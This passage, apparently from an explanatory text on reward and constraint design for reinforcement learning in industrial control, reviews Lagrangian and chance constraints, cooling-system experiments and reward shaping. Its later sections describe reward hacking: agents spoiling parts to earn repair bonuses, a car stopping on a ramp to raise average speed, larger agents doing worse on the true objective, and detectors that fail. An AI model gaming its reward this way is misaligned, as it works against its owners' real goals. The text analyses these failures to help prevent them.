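Here $\pi$ is the policy, $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$, and $c_t$ is a "cost", which can be any quantity the owner wants to cap, such as scrapped parts or tons of carbon dioxide. The limit is $d$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over everything random in the plant.

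The dominant method, according to Rawat, turns the limit back into a penalty, but one that the algorithm adjusts during training. The agent trains on $r_t - \lambda c_t$, where $\lambda$ is the *Lagrange multiplier*. After each round, the algorithm compares the total cost $C$ under the current policy with the limit and updates the multiplier:

$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\ \lambda + \eta\,(C - d)\big)$$

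The step size $\eta$ is a small positive number. The multiplier grows while the agent is over the limit and shrinks, though never below zero, while the agent is under it. If no policy can meet the limit, the multiplier never stops rising. This would happen on the invented machine with a scrap limit of 0.5%, because even its slowest speed scraps 1%.

The multiplier that solves the problem exactly is the amount by which the return would rise if the owner loosened the limit by one unit. Rawat illustrates this with a simulated factory that has a carbon budget. In each period, the agent chooses how many units to make and whether to use dirty energy, which costs 2 per unit and emits 3 tons, or clean energy, which costs 5 and emits half a ton. The exact multiplier is 1.20 per ton, which matches the cost of avoiding a ton by switching to clean energy, since clean energy costs 3 more per unit and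 emits 2.5 tons less. If the factory could buy emission permits for less than 1.20 a ton, it would gain by buying them.

Without a limit, Rawat's agent emitted 99.1 tons (discounted) against a budget of 31.35. With the multiplier, emissions fell to 28.4 tons, and the return was 178.4, compared with 186.4 for the exact solution. The learned multiplier settled at 1.40, somewhat too high. These figures are averages over ten training runs. The standard error for emissions was 3.6 tons, which implies a standard deviation of about 11 tons between runs, so some runs probably exceeded the budget.

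A limit gives the agent no reason to do better than the limit requires. If less scrap always saves money, the cost of material should stay in the reward even when scrap also has a limit. On the invented machine, an agent trained on profit runs at speed 80 and scraps 2%, so a 5% limit changes nothing and its multiplier is zero. The limit starts to matter when the reward leaves out the cost of scrap.

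### How an agent exploits an average limit

Suppose the agent on the invented machine earns one point per good part, and the owner caps scrap at an average of 5% of the parts started. At speed 80 the machine scraps 1.6 parts an hour, which is 2.4 below the limit of 4. At speed 100 it scraps 8 an hour, which is 3 above the limit of 5. The agent can therefore run four hours at speed 100 for every five at speed 80 and still average 5% scrap.

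The best policy does this, running at 100 for 44% of the hours and at 80 for the rest, and averages 84.4 good parts an hour. It meets the limit on average, but scraps 8% of parts during the hours at 100. Mixtures like this are normal, because the best policy under one average limit may need to combine two fixed policies. Rawat notes that with $K$ limits, it may need to combine up to $K+1$.

If the owner instead requires every hour's speed to have an expected scrap rate of at most 5%, the agent must always run at 80 and makes 78.4 good parts an hour, six fewer than with a cap on the average. The cap on the average is the right one if the owner is worried about the month's material bill, but the hourly cap is better if each hour's output goes to a different customer and inspection misses some defects.

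The average is the wrong quantity to use for a safety limit. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) uses the example of a maximum temperature and warns that a limit on expected cost does not prohibit individual violations. It only keeps the average over many runs below a threshold.

Discounting also lets an agent game the limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$, an agent that can tell how long it has been running could run at 80 for the first eight hours and at 100 from then on. The hours from the ninth onwards carry only 43% of the total weight, so the agent would meet the discounted limit even though, in the long run, almost every hour has 8% scrap. Capping the plain average over each shift would prevent this. A shorter period leaves the agent less room to offset bad hours with good ones.

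A limit that applies in every period can also lead the agent to outcomes that no weighted sum would select. The invented reactor from the discussion of Pareto fronts could make 10 tonnes of one product, 10 tonnes of the other, or 4 tonnes of each, and no weighted sum selected the last option. If the owner asks for as much of product A as possible with at least 4 tonnes of B every day, the agent has to make 4 tonnes of each. If B only has to average 4 tonnes a day, the agent goes back to specialising, making only B on 40% of days and only A on the rest.

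The multiplier also has a problem with mixtures. On the invented machine, its exact value is about 2.52 good parts for each scrapped part over the limit. Below that value the agent picks speed 100, and above it 80. If the agent always picks the single best speed, training will swing between the two, with about 44% of the rounds at 100. An engineer who stops training at an arbitrary point may get a policy that breaks the limit all the time. Rawat describes adjusting the multiplier with a PID controller, the standard feedback controller, which responds to the error, its sum and its rate of change. This damps the swings, but someone still has to test the final policy.

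### Limits on the chance of a violation

A *chance constraint* caps the probability of breaking a limit. The owner might require that scrap stay at or below 5% in at least 95% of hours. If parts fail independently, the invented machine exceeds 5% scrap in about 2% of hours at speed 80, by chance, and in about 82% of hours at speed 100. The agent can therefore run at 100 in only about 3% of hours. Raising the requirement from 95% to 99% of hours would force the agent to run mostly at 60, and output would fall to about 66 good parts an hour.

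The period over which violations are counted also matters. At speed 80, about one eight-hour shift in six contains at least one hour above 5%, so requiring 95% of shifts to be free of violations is much stricter than requiring the same of 95% of hours. But once a shift has had one bad hour, further bad hours don't count, so the constraint gives the agent no reason to avoid them during the rest of that shift. Chance constraints generally count violations and ignore how severe they are.

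Pan and colleagues applied the strict version, in which a whole batch must stay within its limits, to two simulated processes. They trained one neural network to predict the return from each action, and one for each limit to predict the worst violation in the rest of the batch. The agent picks the action with the highest predicted return among those whose predicted worst violation stays below the limit by a safety margin. They then simulated many batches with the trained agent and adjusted the margins until the share of batches with a violation reached a target.

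The margins made violations much rarer in both processes, but reduced output far more in the second. In the first process, microorganisms produce a pigment over 240 hours, with limits on nitrate and on the ratio of product to biomass. Without margins, 82% of batches broke a limit. With them, 1% did, and the final concentration of pigment fell by only about 2%. The second process runs in a chemical reactor that must stay below 420 kelvin and 800 litres. Margins cut the share of batches that broke a limit from 44% to 9%, but output fell by 22%.

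The high violation rates without margins are to be expected, because the most productive way to run a process is often right at a limit, where small random variations push many batches over it. In the same tests, model predictive control, which repeatedly plans ahead with a model of the plant, also broke limits in 53% of batches in the first process and 66% in the second. But it was a weak benchmark because it planned with the model's nominal values without accounting for their uncertainty.

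Predictive controllers can also use chance constraints. *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) compares controllers with and without a 95% chance constraint on simulated batch processes. The constraint made violations ten to a hundred times smaller but slowed improvement from batch to batch. Without it, the controller kept committing large violations even when its data already included actions that had caused them.

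### Limits enforced outside the agent

A 9% chance of exceeding 420 kelvin means roughly one batch in eleven, which is far too many if the reactor becomes dangerous at that temperature. More sophisticated training reduces such failures but doesn't eliminate them. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) tested controllers on simulations of papermaking and of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard chemical-plant model. They called a policy unsafe if it failed in more than 5% of scenarios, some of which included disturbances such as sensor noise and delays.

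Among agents trained with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common learning algorithm, 29.4% were unsafe. Adding a Lagrange multiplier cut this to 14.2%. Constrained policy optimisation, which tries to respect the limits at every update, reduced it to 12.8%, and the figure for predictive control with chance constraints was 14.6%. The constraints roughly halved the failures but still left about one policy in seven or eight unsafe.

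With a *hard limit*, software outside the agent blocks or corrects a forbidden action before it reaches the equipment. Plants usually add interlocks and operators who can take over. The agent can't break a hard limit to earn more reward, however badly it has learned. But software can only guarantee what it directly controls. It can hold the invented machine to a speed cap of 80 every hour, but it can't guarantee a limit on defective parts, because their number depends partly on chance.

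The table compares four ways to give the invented machine a rule about scrap. The agent still earns one point per good part.

| Rule | Resulting speeds | Good parts per hour | Hours above 5% scrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty of 2 points per scrapped part | 100 always | 92.0 | 82% |
| Average scrap of at most 5% | 100 for 44% of hours, otherwise 80 | 84.4 | 38% |
| At most 5% of hours above 5% scrap | 100 for 3% of hours, otherwise 80 | 78.9 | 5% |
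| Speed capped at 80 by outside software | 80 always | 78.4 | 2% |

The speed cap is much simpler than the chance constraint and looks almost as good, but only because someone already knew 80 was the right cap. On a machine whose scrap rate depends on temperature, tool wear and material supplier, a fixed cap would be too strict on some days and too loose on others.

Brandner and Lucia kept penalties in the reward for their polymer reactor but also restricted what the agent could do. The agent filled in 14 numbers in a recipe of the kind that experts write, such as how fast to increase the feed and what temperature to aim for. Ordinary PI controllers (PID controllers without the rate-of-change term) handled the moment-to-moment control. The best agent for each of the three reward formulas broke no limits in the 50 test batches and finished more than an hour sooner, on average, than the hand-tuned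 recipe. Since the penalties remained, the improvement came from the restriction. The result is encouraging, but with only 50 batches, the true violation rate could still be as high as about 6%.

### Cooling buildings with limits

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) tested limits in an agent that ran real equipment. The team came from DeepMind, Google and Trane, which supplies building management systems. The agent cooled buildings, a job that resembles process control in a factory. It used 50 inputs, recorded every five minutes, to choose 12 settings, including water temperatures, flow rates and the number of pumps to run.

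The reward was the negative of the energy used in those five minutes. Everything else the owners cared about went into limits, 59 on the settings and 24 on sensor readings such as the temperature of the water supply.

The team found it very hard to get specific penalty values for the readings from the people who ran the buildings, although penalties might have suited readings where small violations were acceptable. A facility manager could easily say whether something was wrong in a given situation, but setting a penalty would have meant saying how much electricity one degree too many was worth. A strict guarantee was also impossible, because future readings depend partly on things like the weather.

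The team's solution was to filter actions by their predicted consequences. Every five minutes, the software did the following:

1. It generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfied all 59 limits on settings.
2. For each combination, ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the highest or lowest value of each limited reading over the next 15 minutes. The networks had the same design but different random starting points.
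3. It discarded any combination for which a predicted reading, plus a margin for uncertainty, would break a limit. The margin was one standard deviation of the ten networks' predictions.
4. From the rest, it usually chose the combination with the lowest predicted energy use, again with a margin for uncertainty. About 5% of the time it tried a promising but less certain combination in order to learn.

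For example, the limit on the water supply might be 45°F and the average prediction 44.6°F (the predictions here are made up). If the ten networks nearly agree, with a standard deviation of 0.2°F, the sum of the average and the standard deviation is 44.8°F and the combination passes. If the standard deviation is 0.6°F, the sum is 45.2°F and the software discards the combination. The agent therefore stays further from a limit when its predictions are uncertain, much like the safety margins in Pan's method.

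The experiments ran for three months at each of two sites, a university campus and a building with shops, restaurants, apartments and a clinic. Weather affects energy use too much for a simple before-and-after comparison, so the agent and the existing rule-based controller ran on alternate days. The team left out the first two hours after every handover and compared only hours with similar outdoor temperatures and cooling demand. The agent used about 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other.

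These results are good, especially since the team had already tuned the rule-based controllers. Savings were smaller in hot weather with high demand, probably because equipment running near full capacity leaves few choices. The team couldn't tell how much each part of the system contributed because testing the parts separately would have taken too long.

The agent kept its readings within the limits most of the time, about as often as the rule-based controller did. Some limits were so tight that both controllers broke them, and the team had to correct these with Trane. Sometimes the limits conflicted, leaving no option that satisfied them all, and control went back to the rule-based controller. The team also noticed the rule-based controller taking actions that limits had stopped the agent from taking, and relaxed those limits too.

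The limits needed a lot of manual tuning, just as weights would have, but engineers could discuss them in degrees and flow rates and check a proposed limit against what the existing controller did safely.

One limit was that chillers, the large refrigeration machines, must not switch on and off more than once every two hours. The networks predicted only 15 minutes ahead, so an agent relying on them could switch off a chiller that the building would need an hour later. The team therefore used handwritten rules, instead of the learned part of the agent, to decide how many chillers to run.

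The agent also used the full range that a limit allowed. At one point the sensor inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the main supply sensor, which had a limit of 45°F. The agent learned to set the chiller to 47°F so that the main sensor read exactly 45°F. Luo and colleagues count this as an improvement, but that depends on the main sensor being right. If the chiller's sensor was right instead, the water was 2°F too warm and the main sensor didn't show it.

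## How much do the timing and shape of a reward matter?

Two reward formulas can measure the same goal but produce agents that behave differently. The formulas may differ in timing, as when one gives a reward after every action and the other only at the end of a shift. They may also differ in shape, as when one falls steadily while an order waits and the other drops in steps. In one simulated scheduling task, described below, the average order waited 13 days under one formula and 42 days under another.

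### Dense and sparse rewards

A reward can be *dense*, arriving after every action, or *sparse*, arriving rarely and often only at the end of an *episode*. An episode is a stretch of training with a beginning and an end, such as one shift or one list of orders.

Sparse rewards tend to be closer to what the owner wants. In job-shop scheduling, where each job has to visit several machines in a fixed order, a common goal is a short *makespan*, the time from the start of the first job to the end of the last. Nobody knows the makespan until the last job ends, so the obvious reward is zero at every step except the last, when it is minus the makespan. An agent that has made 200 decisions then has to work out from a single number which of them were good. This is called the credit-assignment problem, and an agent usually needs a great many episodes to overcome it.

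*Solving the Job Shop Scheduling Problem with Graph Neural Networks* (2025) describes a dense reward that eases the problem without changing the goal. After each decision, the software calculates $H$, a lower bound on the makespan given the decisions so far, and pays the agent

$$R = H(s_k) - H(s_{k+1})$$

where $s_k$ is the state before the decision and $s_{k+1}$ the state after it. Suppose $H$ starts at 40 hours (these numbers are made up). The first decision leaves it there, the second raises it to 43, and the last raises it to 47, which is then the makespan. The agent receives 0, −3 and −4, so it finds out straight away which decisions cost time. The rewards add up to −7, the starting bound minus the makespan. The agent can't affect the starting bound, so the schedule with the highest total is still the one with the shortest makespan, as long as later rewards count in full ($\gamma =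 1$).

### Steps, lines and curves

The shape of a reward is how it changes as a measure gets better or worse. The table shows five shapes from *Optimizing Production Planning and Control* (Wegmann, Gruenhag and colleagues, 2025). The variable $w$ is an order's waiting time, rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

| Shape | Formula | $w=0$ | $w=0.1$ | $w=0.3$ | $w=0.6$ | $w=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
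| Stepped | 1 for no wait, 0.5 up to 0.3, then 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Linear | $1-w$ | 1 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0 |
| Exponential | $2^{1-w}-1$ | 1 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.32 | 0 |
| Squared | $(1-w)^2$ | 1 | 0.81 | 0.49 | 0.16 | 0 |
| Cubic | $(1-w)^3$ | 1 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.06 | 0 |

The stepped function is easy to explain to a planner, but once an order is sure to wait longer than 0.3, hurrying it doesn't raise the agent's reward. The squared and cubic functions are steepest near zero. Under the squared function, cutting a wait from 0.1 to 0 earns 0.19 points, but cutting it from 1 to 0.9 earns only 0.01.

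When the agent receives a reward for each order, the squared function also favors unequal waits. If two orders could either both wait 0.3 or wait 0 and 0.6, the linear function gives 1.4 points either way. The squared function gives 0.98 for the equal waits and 1.16 for the unequal ones, so the agent will serve one order at once and let the other wait. An owner who worries most about the longest waits needs a curve that bends the other way, such as $1-w^2$, which gives 1.82 for the equal waits and 1.64 for the unequal ones.

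### 117 reward functions for one shop floor

Wegmann and colleagues, at the Technical University of Munich, took their task from a company that builds special machinery. Each machine takes up floor space during a final stage of installation and testing. The floor has six modules of four fields each, and a machine occupies one, two or four fields. The agent goes through a list of 30 orders and picks the fields and a start date for each. The company mainly wanted to shorten the waiting time, which is the gap between an order's arrival at this stage and its start. It also wanted more orders delivered on time.

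The agents learned with PPO, on lists drawn at random from a database of 10,971 orders. The team tested every trained agent on five fixed sets of 30 consecutive orders, with ten schedules per set. It started with the stepped function, changed one feature of the formula at a time, and built each new change on the best version so far. It repeated this process for rewards based on waiting time, on-time delivery and both, for a total of 117 functions.

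| Reward function | Average wait (days) | Delivered on time |
|---|---|---|
| Stepped (the starting point) | 16.3 | 42.7% |
| Squared | about 16 | about 48% |
| Cubic (the best) | 12.8 | 49.5% |
| Worst results reported | 42.3 | 13.5% |

The best reward function used only waiting time, yet it also gave the best on-time delivery. This is plausible because an order that starts sooner usually finishes sooner. Agents can also game an on-time rate.

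Timing mattered more than the choice between the stepped, linear, squared and exponential shapes, which made little difference. Mixing an end-of-episode reward into the squared function at 25%, 50% or 75% gave worse results than the squared function alone, and functions with no dense part did worse still. Stretching the reward's range from 0–1 to 0–16 also hurt performance. If the team did this by multiplying the reward by 16, the best policy stayed the same and the harm came from the learning process, probably because large rewards cause large, erratic updates to the network.

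It is harder to say why the best function won. Wegmann and colleagues write it as

$$r = (1 - \text{mean waiting time})^3$$

but don't say when the agent receives it. If the mean covers the orders scheduled so far and the agent receives the reward after each order, the result fits the others. If the mean covers the finished schedule, the winner is itself an end-of-episode reward, the kind that did badly in the rest of the study. Either way, the formula differs from the squared one in using a mean as well as in its exponent, so the cube may not deserve the credit.

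The gain over the starting function is probably somewhat inflated, because the team chose the best of 117 candidates on the same five test sets that it used to report the result. The study also covers only one use case. Even the best agent delivered just over half of the orders late, and the study didn't compare it with a human planner or a simple scheduling rule. The study is good evidence that the reward formula can make a large difference to an agent, but it isn't enough to decide whether the company should use an agent.

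### Penalising forbidden actions or blocking them

A scheduling agent can choose an impossible option, such as a field that another machine already occupies. Designers can subtract points from the reward for this, have the software reject the choice and make the agent choose again, or use *action masking*, which sets the probability of every forbidden action to zero before the agent chooses.

In the Munich study, the agent always had to choose again after a forbidden choice, and some reward functions also added a penalty. Strong penalties made the results much worse, and the best function had none, probably because an untrained agent constantly makes forbidden choices. In the wafer-factory simulation described next, new agents made between 1.5 and 3 invalid choices for every action they carried out. If the agent had lost one point for each invalid choice and gained at most one for a valid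 action, even a perfect action would have left it with a net loss of 0.5 to 2 points. It would mostly have learned about penalties, with little signal left to separate a good schedule from a poor one.

Masking avoids this, although Wegmann and colleagues report no direct comparison with it. Like a hard limit, masking works only for actions that software can recognise as forbidden in advance, such as choosing an occupied field.

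### Paying at the start or at the end

An older study, *Designing an adaptive production control system using reinforcement learning* (Kuhnle, Kaiser and colleagues, 2020), shows in unusual detail which behaviour each reward produces in a simulated semiconductor factory. The simulation covers one work centre with eight machines and three stations where orders arrive and leave. The agent controls a transporter that carries one order at a time from a station to a machine and, after processing, back to a station. In the results below, the transporter is slow and is the work centre's bottleneck. Each figure is an average over three simulation runs, and waiting times are in arbitrary units.

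The simplest reward pays a fixed amount for loading an order onto a machine and another for taking a finished order away.

| Points for loading | Points for unloading | Machine utilisation | Average wait | Average number of orders in the system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 66.5% | 139.2 | 18.4 |
| 0.75 | 0.25 | 66.5% | 136.6 | 18.0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 64.3% | 97.5 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 60.8% | 76.8 | 5.9 |
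| 0 | 1 | 60.3% | 73.4 | 5.7 |

Every order needs one loading and one unloading, so all five formulas give a total of one point per completed order and differ only in when they give it. The discount factor was 0.9 per action, so a point 20 actions away was worth 12% of a point now. Agents rewarded for loading filled the work centre with orders, while agents rewarded for unloading cleared it. Moving the whole reward from loading to unloading almost halved the waiting time but lowered utilisation by about six percentage points.

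Kuhnle and colleagues also rewarded the measures directly. With relevant information in the state, an agent rewarded for utilisation kept the machines busy 78.0% of the time, but orders waited 101.6 units. An agent rewarded for short waits reduced the wait to 76.0 units, but utilisation was only 55.7%. Oddly, the shortest wait in this scenario, 69.4 units, came from a utilisation reward that gave three times as much reward for unloading as for loading, and utilisation was 77.1%. The factory-style rule "first in, first out" did worse than that agent on both measures, with a wait of 81.8 units and utilisation of 69.0%.

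The waiting-time reward may have performed poorly partly because of its formula, $e^{-0.1\,WT} - 0.5$, where $WT$ is the normalised wait of the order that the agent moves. The reward is negative when $WT$ exceeds about 7, while an invalid move scores zero, so the agent could score less for moving an old order than for making an invalid move. How often this happened depends on the normalisation, which the paper doesn't specify.

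Adding the two rewards together didn't help much either. As the weight on waiting time rose from 0.25 to 0.5 to 0.75, the average wait rose from 91.4 to 91.7 to 97.7, though an engineer would expect it to fall. The team suspects that the agent could not connect the state information to the combined reward.

Sparse rewards failed at an earlier stage. When the agent received a point only for every hundredth valid move, it kept choosing only invalid moves for over a million steps. More frequent rewards helped, but the agents still did worse than those with dense rewards, and the team gave up on sparse rewards before trying them on utilisation or waiting time. However, Kuhnle and colleagues warn that dense rewards build in what engineers already believe and may lead the agent away from a better strategy that no engineer knows.

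The rule for ending an episode also affected behaviour. Production has no natural end, so the team had to choose where each episode stopped. When episodes ended after 100 loadings, the agent fitted in extra unloadings, which earned reward without bringing the end closer. With the waiting-time reward, orders waited 72.8 time units on average under this rule, compared with 83.8 when episodes ended after 100 unloadings.

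### Rewarding improvement over a simple rule

Changing one feature at a time, as the Munich team did, can miss combinations that work well. *Adaptive distributed event-driven reinforcement learning* (Wu, 2026), a University of Glasgow thesis, provides a clear example. Wu simulated a job shop with five work centres, random arrivals, breakdowns and changeovers. At each decision, an agent picks one of several dispatching rules. Its two goals are low tardiness (how long after their due dates jobs finish) and little setup time, and it takes the weights for these goals as an input.

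Wu varied two features of the reward, the first of which is how it treats early jobs. In one version, each hour early adds one point and each hour late subtracts ten, so finishing one job ten hours early offsets finishing another an hour late, though the late job's customer may still be unhappy. In the other version, only lateness affects the reward.

The second feature is that the reward measures how much the agent's job sequence improves on a reference sequence for the same waiting jobs. The reference is either the current queue order or the sequence that a good simple rule would choose. This comparison removes some of the effect of luck, since every sequence has late jobs on a busy day.

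Wu tested 51 weightings for each combination and measured the average distance from points on the Pareto front to the nearest result, and the average distance from each result to the front. Lower is better for both.

| Early jobs | Reference | Front to results | Results to front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earn points | Queue | 161.3 | 54.8 |
| Earn nothing | Queue | 58.5 | 80.6 |
| Earn points | Simple rule | 24.6 | 81.6 |
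| Earn nothing | Simple rule | 5.3 | 22.4 |

Someone who started from the first row, changed one feature at a time and looked only at the last column would have rejected both changes, because each one on its own makes the distance longer. Together they cut it by more than half. (The front here is an approximation, as nobody knows the true one for a simulation like this, so the exact distances deserve some caution.)

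Wu also found that, with all the weight on setup time, the number of waiting jobs and the number of different job types among them were the two inputs that most influenced the agents' choices in four of the five work centres. One would expect this from agents that group similar jobs together.

### Reward shaping and the repair loop

*Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards, such as the Opel cell's bonuses for keeping stations busy, to make learning faster. But the extra rewards can change which policy is best.

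Suppose the invented machine gets a repair bench that can fix any defective part for 2 euros. The agent now also decides when to send parts there. Early in training it rarely does, so the engineer adds a 2-euro bonus for each repaired part. In the table, the agent has every defective part repaired and the plant sells them all.

| Speed | Parts repaired per hour | Profit (euros per hour) | Reward with repair bonus | Reward with potential-based shaping |
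|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.6 | 81.2 | 82.4 | 81.2 |
| 80 | 1.6 | 106.4 | 109.6 | 106.4 |
| 100 | 8 | 120.0 | 136.0 | 120.0 |
| 120 | 30 | 101.6 | 161.6 | 101.6 |

The best speed is 100 without the bonus, but the agent runs at 120 with it because that speed produces the most defects to repair. The reward rises to 161.60 euros while the profit falls by 18.40 euros. Any bonus above about 0.84 euros per repair causes this.

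Klassen's lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), describe a similar result in a real experiment from 1998. Randløv and Alstrøm trained an agent to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not penalise it for riding away. The agent learned to ride in circles near the starting point, because it earned reward on one half of each circle and lost nothing on the other.

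The remedy comes from Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*. The engineer gives every state $s$ a number $\Phi(s)$, called its potential, and adds only the following to the ordinary reward when the plant moves from state $s$ to state $s'$:

$$F = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

For the repair bench, the potential could be −2 euros for each defective part waiting. If we ignore discounting, the agent loses 2 euros whenever a new defect lowers the potential, and gets them back when it repairs the part, so it earns nothing extra by spoiling a part and then repairing it. This is why the last column of the table matches the profit column. The agent is still rewarded immediately for each repair.

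The best policy stays the same because the additions cancel along any path through the states. With $\gamma$ below 1 and potentials that stay within bounds, the total over a run that starts in $s_0$ is

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = -\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of every later state is added when the agent arrives and subtracted when it leaves, so only the starting potential remains. The agent has no influence over the starting potential, so every policy's return shifts by the same amount and the ranking of policies stays the same.

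The factor $\gamma$ makes the penalty for a defect and the reward for repairing it cancel out after discounting. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a new defect costs the agent 1.80 euros, and a repair an hour later pays 2 euros, which are worth 1.80 when discounted. If the part waits another hour, the agent receives 0.20 euros for that hour, which offsets the heavier discount on the repair, so the total is still zero.

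The wafer factory shows what can happen without this factor. Moving a point from unloading to loading would be potential-based shaping, with the number of orders on the machines as the potential, if the agent also lost 0.1 points per action for each order still there. This deduction would offset the advantage of getting the point early. Kuhnle's formulas left it out, so agents rewarded at loading had good reason to load as much as they could.

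Wu's comparison with a simple rule isn't potential-based either. It doesn't change the ranking of sequences within a single decision, but over many decisions an agent could in principle gain by steering the shop into situations that the rule handles badly. Wu does not report that this happened.

According to *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, any addition to the reward that is not a difference of potentials may make a worse policy look best, unless the engineer can assume more about the problem. Klassen notes that without discounting, the guarantee also requires the final state to have a potential of zero. For example, if loaded orders had a positive potential when the episode ended, the agent could gain by filling the machines just beforehand.

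Whether potential-based shaping speeds up learning depends on the potential. The ideal potential is the return that the best policy would earn from each state. Nobody knows that return in advance, but a rough estimate can help, such as the bound $H$ in job-shop scheduling. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, proved that for several learning algorithms, shaping has the same effect as using the potentials as the agent's first guesses of its future return.

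These first guesses also matter when an engineer uses shaping. Müller and Kudenko (2025) showed that adding a constant to every potential can make shaping more effective without changing the preferences between states. With $\gamma = 0.9$, adding 10 to every potential lowers every shaping reward by 1. Actions that the agent has already tried then look worse relative to untried ones, so it explores more.

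### Reward functions drafted by language models

Wegmann and colleagues say that their experiments took a lot of computing and manual work. Language models could do some of the work of drafting reward functions. *A MARL Centered Reference Architecture for Large Language Model Augmentation* (2026), a paper on manufacturing, describes two systems that do this. In Eureka, the model writes several reward functions as code, the software trains an agent on each, and the model revises the best ones based on the results. Text2Reward writes the code from a plain-language description of the task. Its rewards matched or beat those written by experts on most of the tasks tested, but these were robot manipulation tasks, not production schedules.

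A factory using a loop like Eureka's would need a fixed measure, such as days of waiting, to compare the draft reward functions. It couldn't compare them by their reward totals, because a function that runs from 0 to 16 can give a higher total than one that runs from 0 to 1 even when it leads to worse schedules.

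## How can a reward formula favour bad operation?

The agent at the repair bench was reward hacking when it spoiled parts and then repaired them to raise its proxy reward at the owner's expense. *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving* (2021) objects that the term unfairly blames the agent, which has only optimised a flawed formula. The paper also warns of subtle loopholes that hold performance back without dominating it, so an engineer watching the agent may not notice them.

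An agent can also run a plant badly because it failed to learn. An engineer can check whether the formula or the training is at fault by calculating the reward for the bad behaviour and for the behaviour the owner wanted. At the repair bench, the bad behaviour earned more, so the formula was at fault. If it had earned less, the training would have been at fault, and a new formula might not have helped.

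### Wrong weights, wrong measures and too narrow a scope

In *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022) sort faulty rewards into three types. They illustrate these with a city where the goals are to keep commutes short and to limit acceleration, which causes emissions.

With *misweighting*, the formula contains the right measures but gives them the wrong weights. If the city's formula penalises acceleration too lightly, the city gets more emissions than it wanted. The invented machine's formula had this fault when it deducted one point for a scrapped part, the same amount it added for a good part, and the agent ran the machine at 100 instead of 80.

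An *ontological* error is the use of a measure that stands for the wrong thing. The city might reward high average speed, assuming that fast traffic means short commutes. Factories often make substitutions like this, sometimes for good reasons. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Production Scheduling via Explainable AI* (2024), the agent's main job was to avoid idle time, but its designers penalised "criticality", the demand for a product over the next 24 hours divided by how long the stock in the buffer will last. The agent learned much better from criticality, probably because it rises before the buffer empties, whereas idle time appears only afterwards. The designers also added a separate penalty for letting any product's buffer fall below 30 minutes.

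A reward has a *scope* error when it measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a time. A city that monitors only its highways can speed them up by pushing the congestion onto local streets. Each of Loffredo's twelve energy-saving agents had this kind of reward, which covered only one stage of the line. A limit on average scrap has a similar gap, because it does not limit scrap in any single hour.

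### When better agents do worse

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt designed nine faulty rewards for four simulated tasks: steering self-driving cars in traffic, setting social-distancing rules in a pandemic, dosing insulin, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They trained agents on each faulty reward, then scored the agents on the true objective, which they had also defined. In their main experiment, they varied the size of the agents' neural networks by a factor of 100 to 10,000.

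| Type of error | Rewards tested | Larger networks did worse on the objective | Sudden change in behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong weights | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong measure | 4 | 3 | 2 |
| Too narrow a scope | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Four of the nine cases caused no such decline, so a faulty reward can be harmless. But with only nine cases, chosen by the team itself, we can't tell which type of error does the most harm in general.

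In the clearest case, a self-driving car had to merge from a ramp onto a highway full of human drivers. The true objective included short commutes, but the reward used average speed instead. Agents with small networks merged and slowed the other traffic slightly, while agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Highway drivers then no longer had to brake, so the average speed rose, but the average commute got longer because the people in the stopped car were stuck.

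The switch from merging to stopping came abruptly at a certain network size, and someone extrapolating from the smaller networks would not have predicted it.

The invented machine shows how making an agent more capable can do harm. Suppose the agent earns one point for every part started, defective or not, and at first can choose only between speeds of 60 and 80. It picks 80, which is also the more profitable speed, so the owner has no reason to doubt the reward. An upgrade then adds speed 100. The agent switches to it, which raises its reward but cuts profit from 101.60 to 96.00 euros an hour. Another upgrade adds speed 120, and the reward rises again while profit falls to 11.60 euros an hour. The formula was wrong from the start, but it did no harm until the agent could choose speeds above 80.

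Similarly, when Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt let the simulated cars adjust their acceleration in finer steps, the reward stayed about level while the true objective fell. In the Atari game, longer training raised both at first and then lowered the true objective.

Checking that the proxy and the objective usually rise and fall together is not enough to rule out reward hacking. In most of the tasks, the two were strongly correlated over 30 test runs, even for trained agents that were hacking the reward. The team also tried to detect hacking automatically by comparing each agent's choices with those of a smaller, trusted agent. Each of the three detectors they report performed about as well as guessing, or worse, on at least one of the five tasks.

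The car on the ramp is clearly a failure, but whether some of the other cases are failures depends on whose objective counts. The larger insulin agents reduced the patient's medical risk, which their reward favoured. The team counts this as a failure because the extra insulin, at \$0.32 a unit, cost more than it saved in emergency visits at \$1,350 each. Many patients would gladly pay the difference.

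The networks were also tiny by current standards (one of the trusted agents had a single hidden layer of four units), so the experiments are best read as an early demonstration. In the same year, Skalse and colleagues formally defined a hackable reward. Researchers have since extended the subject to language models. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) lists ten types of loophole in rules and institutions, as a basis for building test environments. Several would be familiar in a factory, such as manipulating the count when performance is measured in units, or creating problems to earn rewards for solving them, much as the repair agent did. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) calls reward hacking a practical daily issue, and gives the example of a drone that earns reward for hovering near its users while its battery runs dangerously low.

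### The Industrial Benchmark

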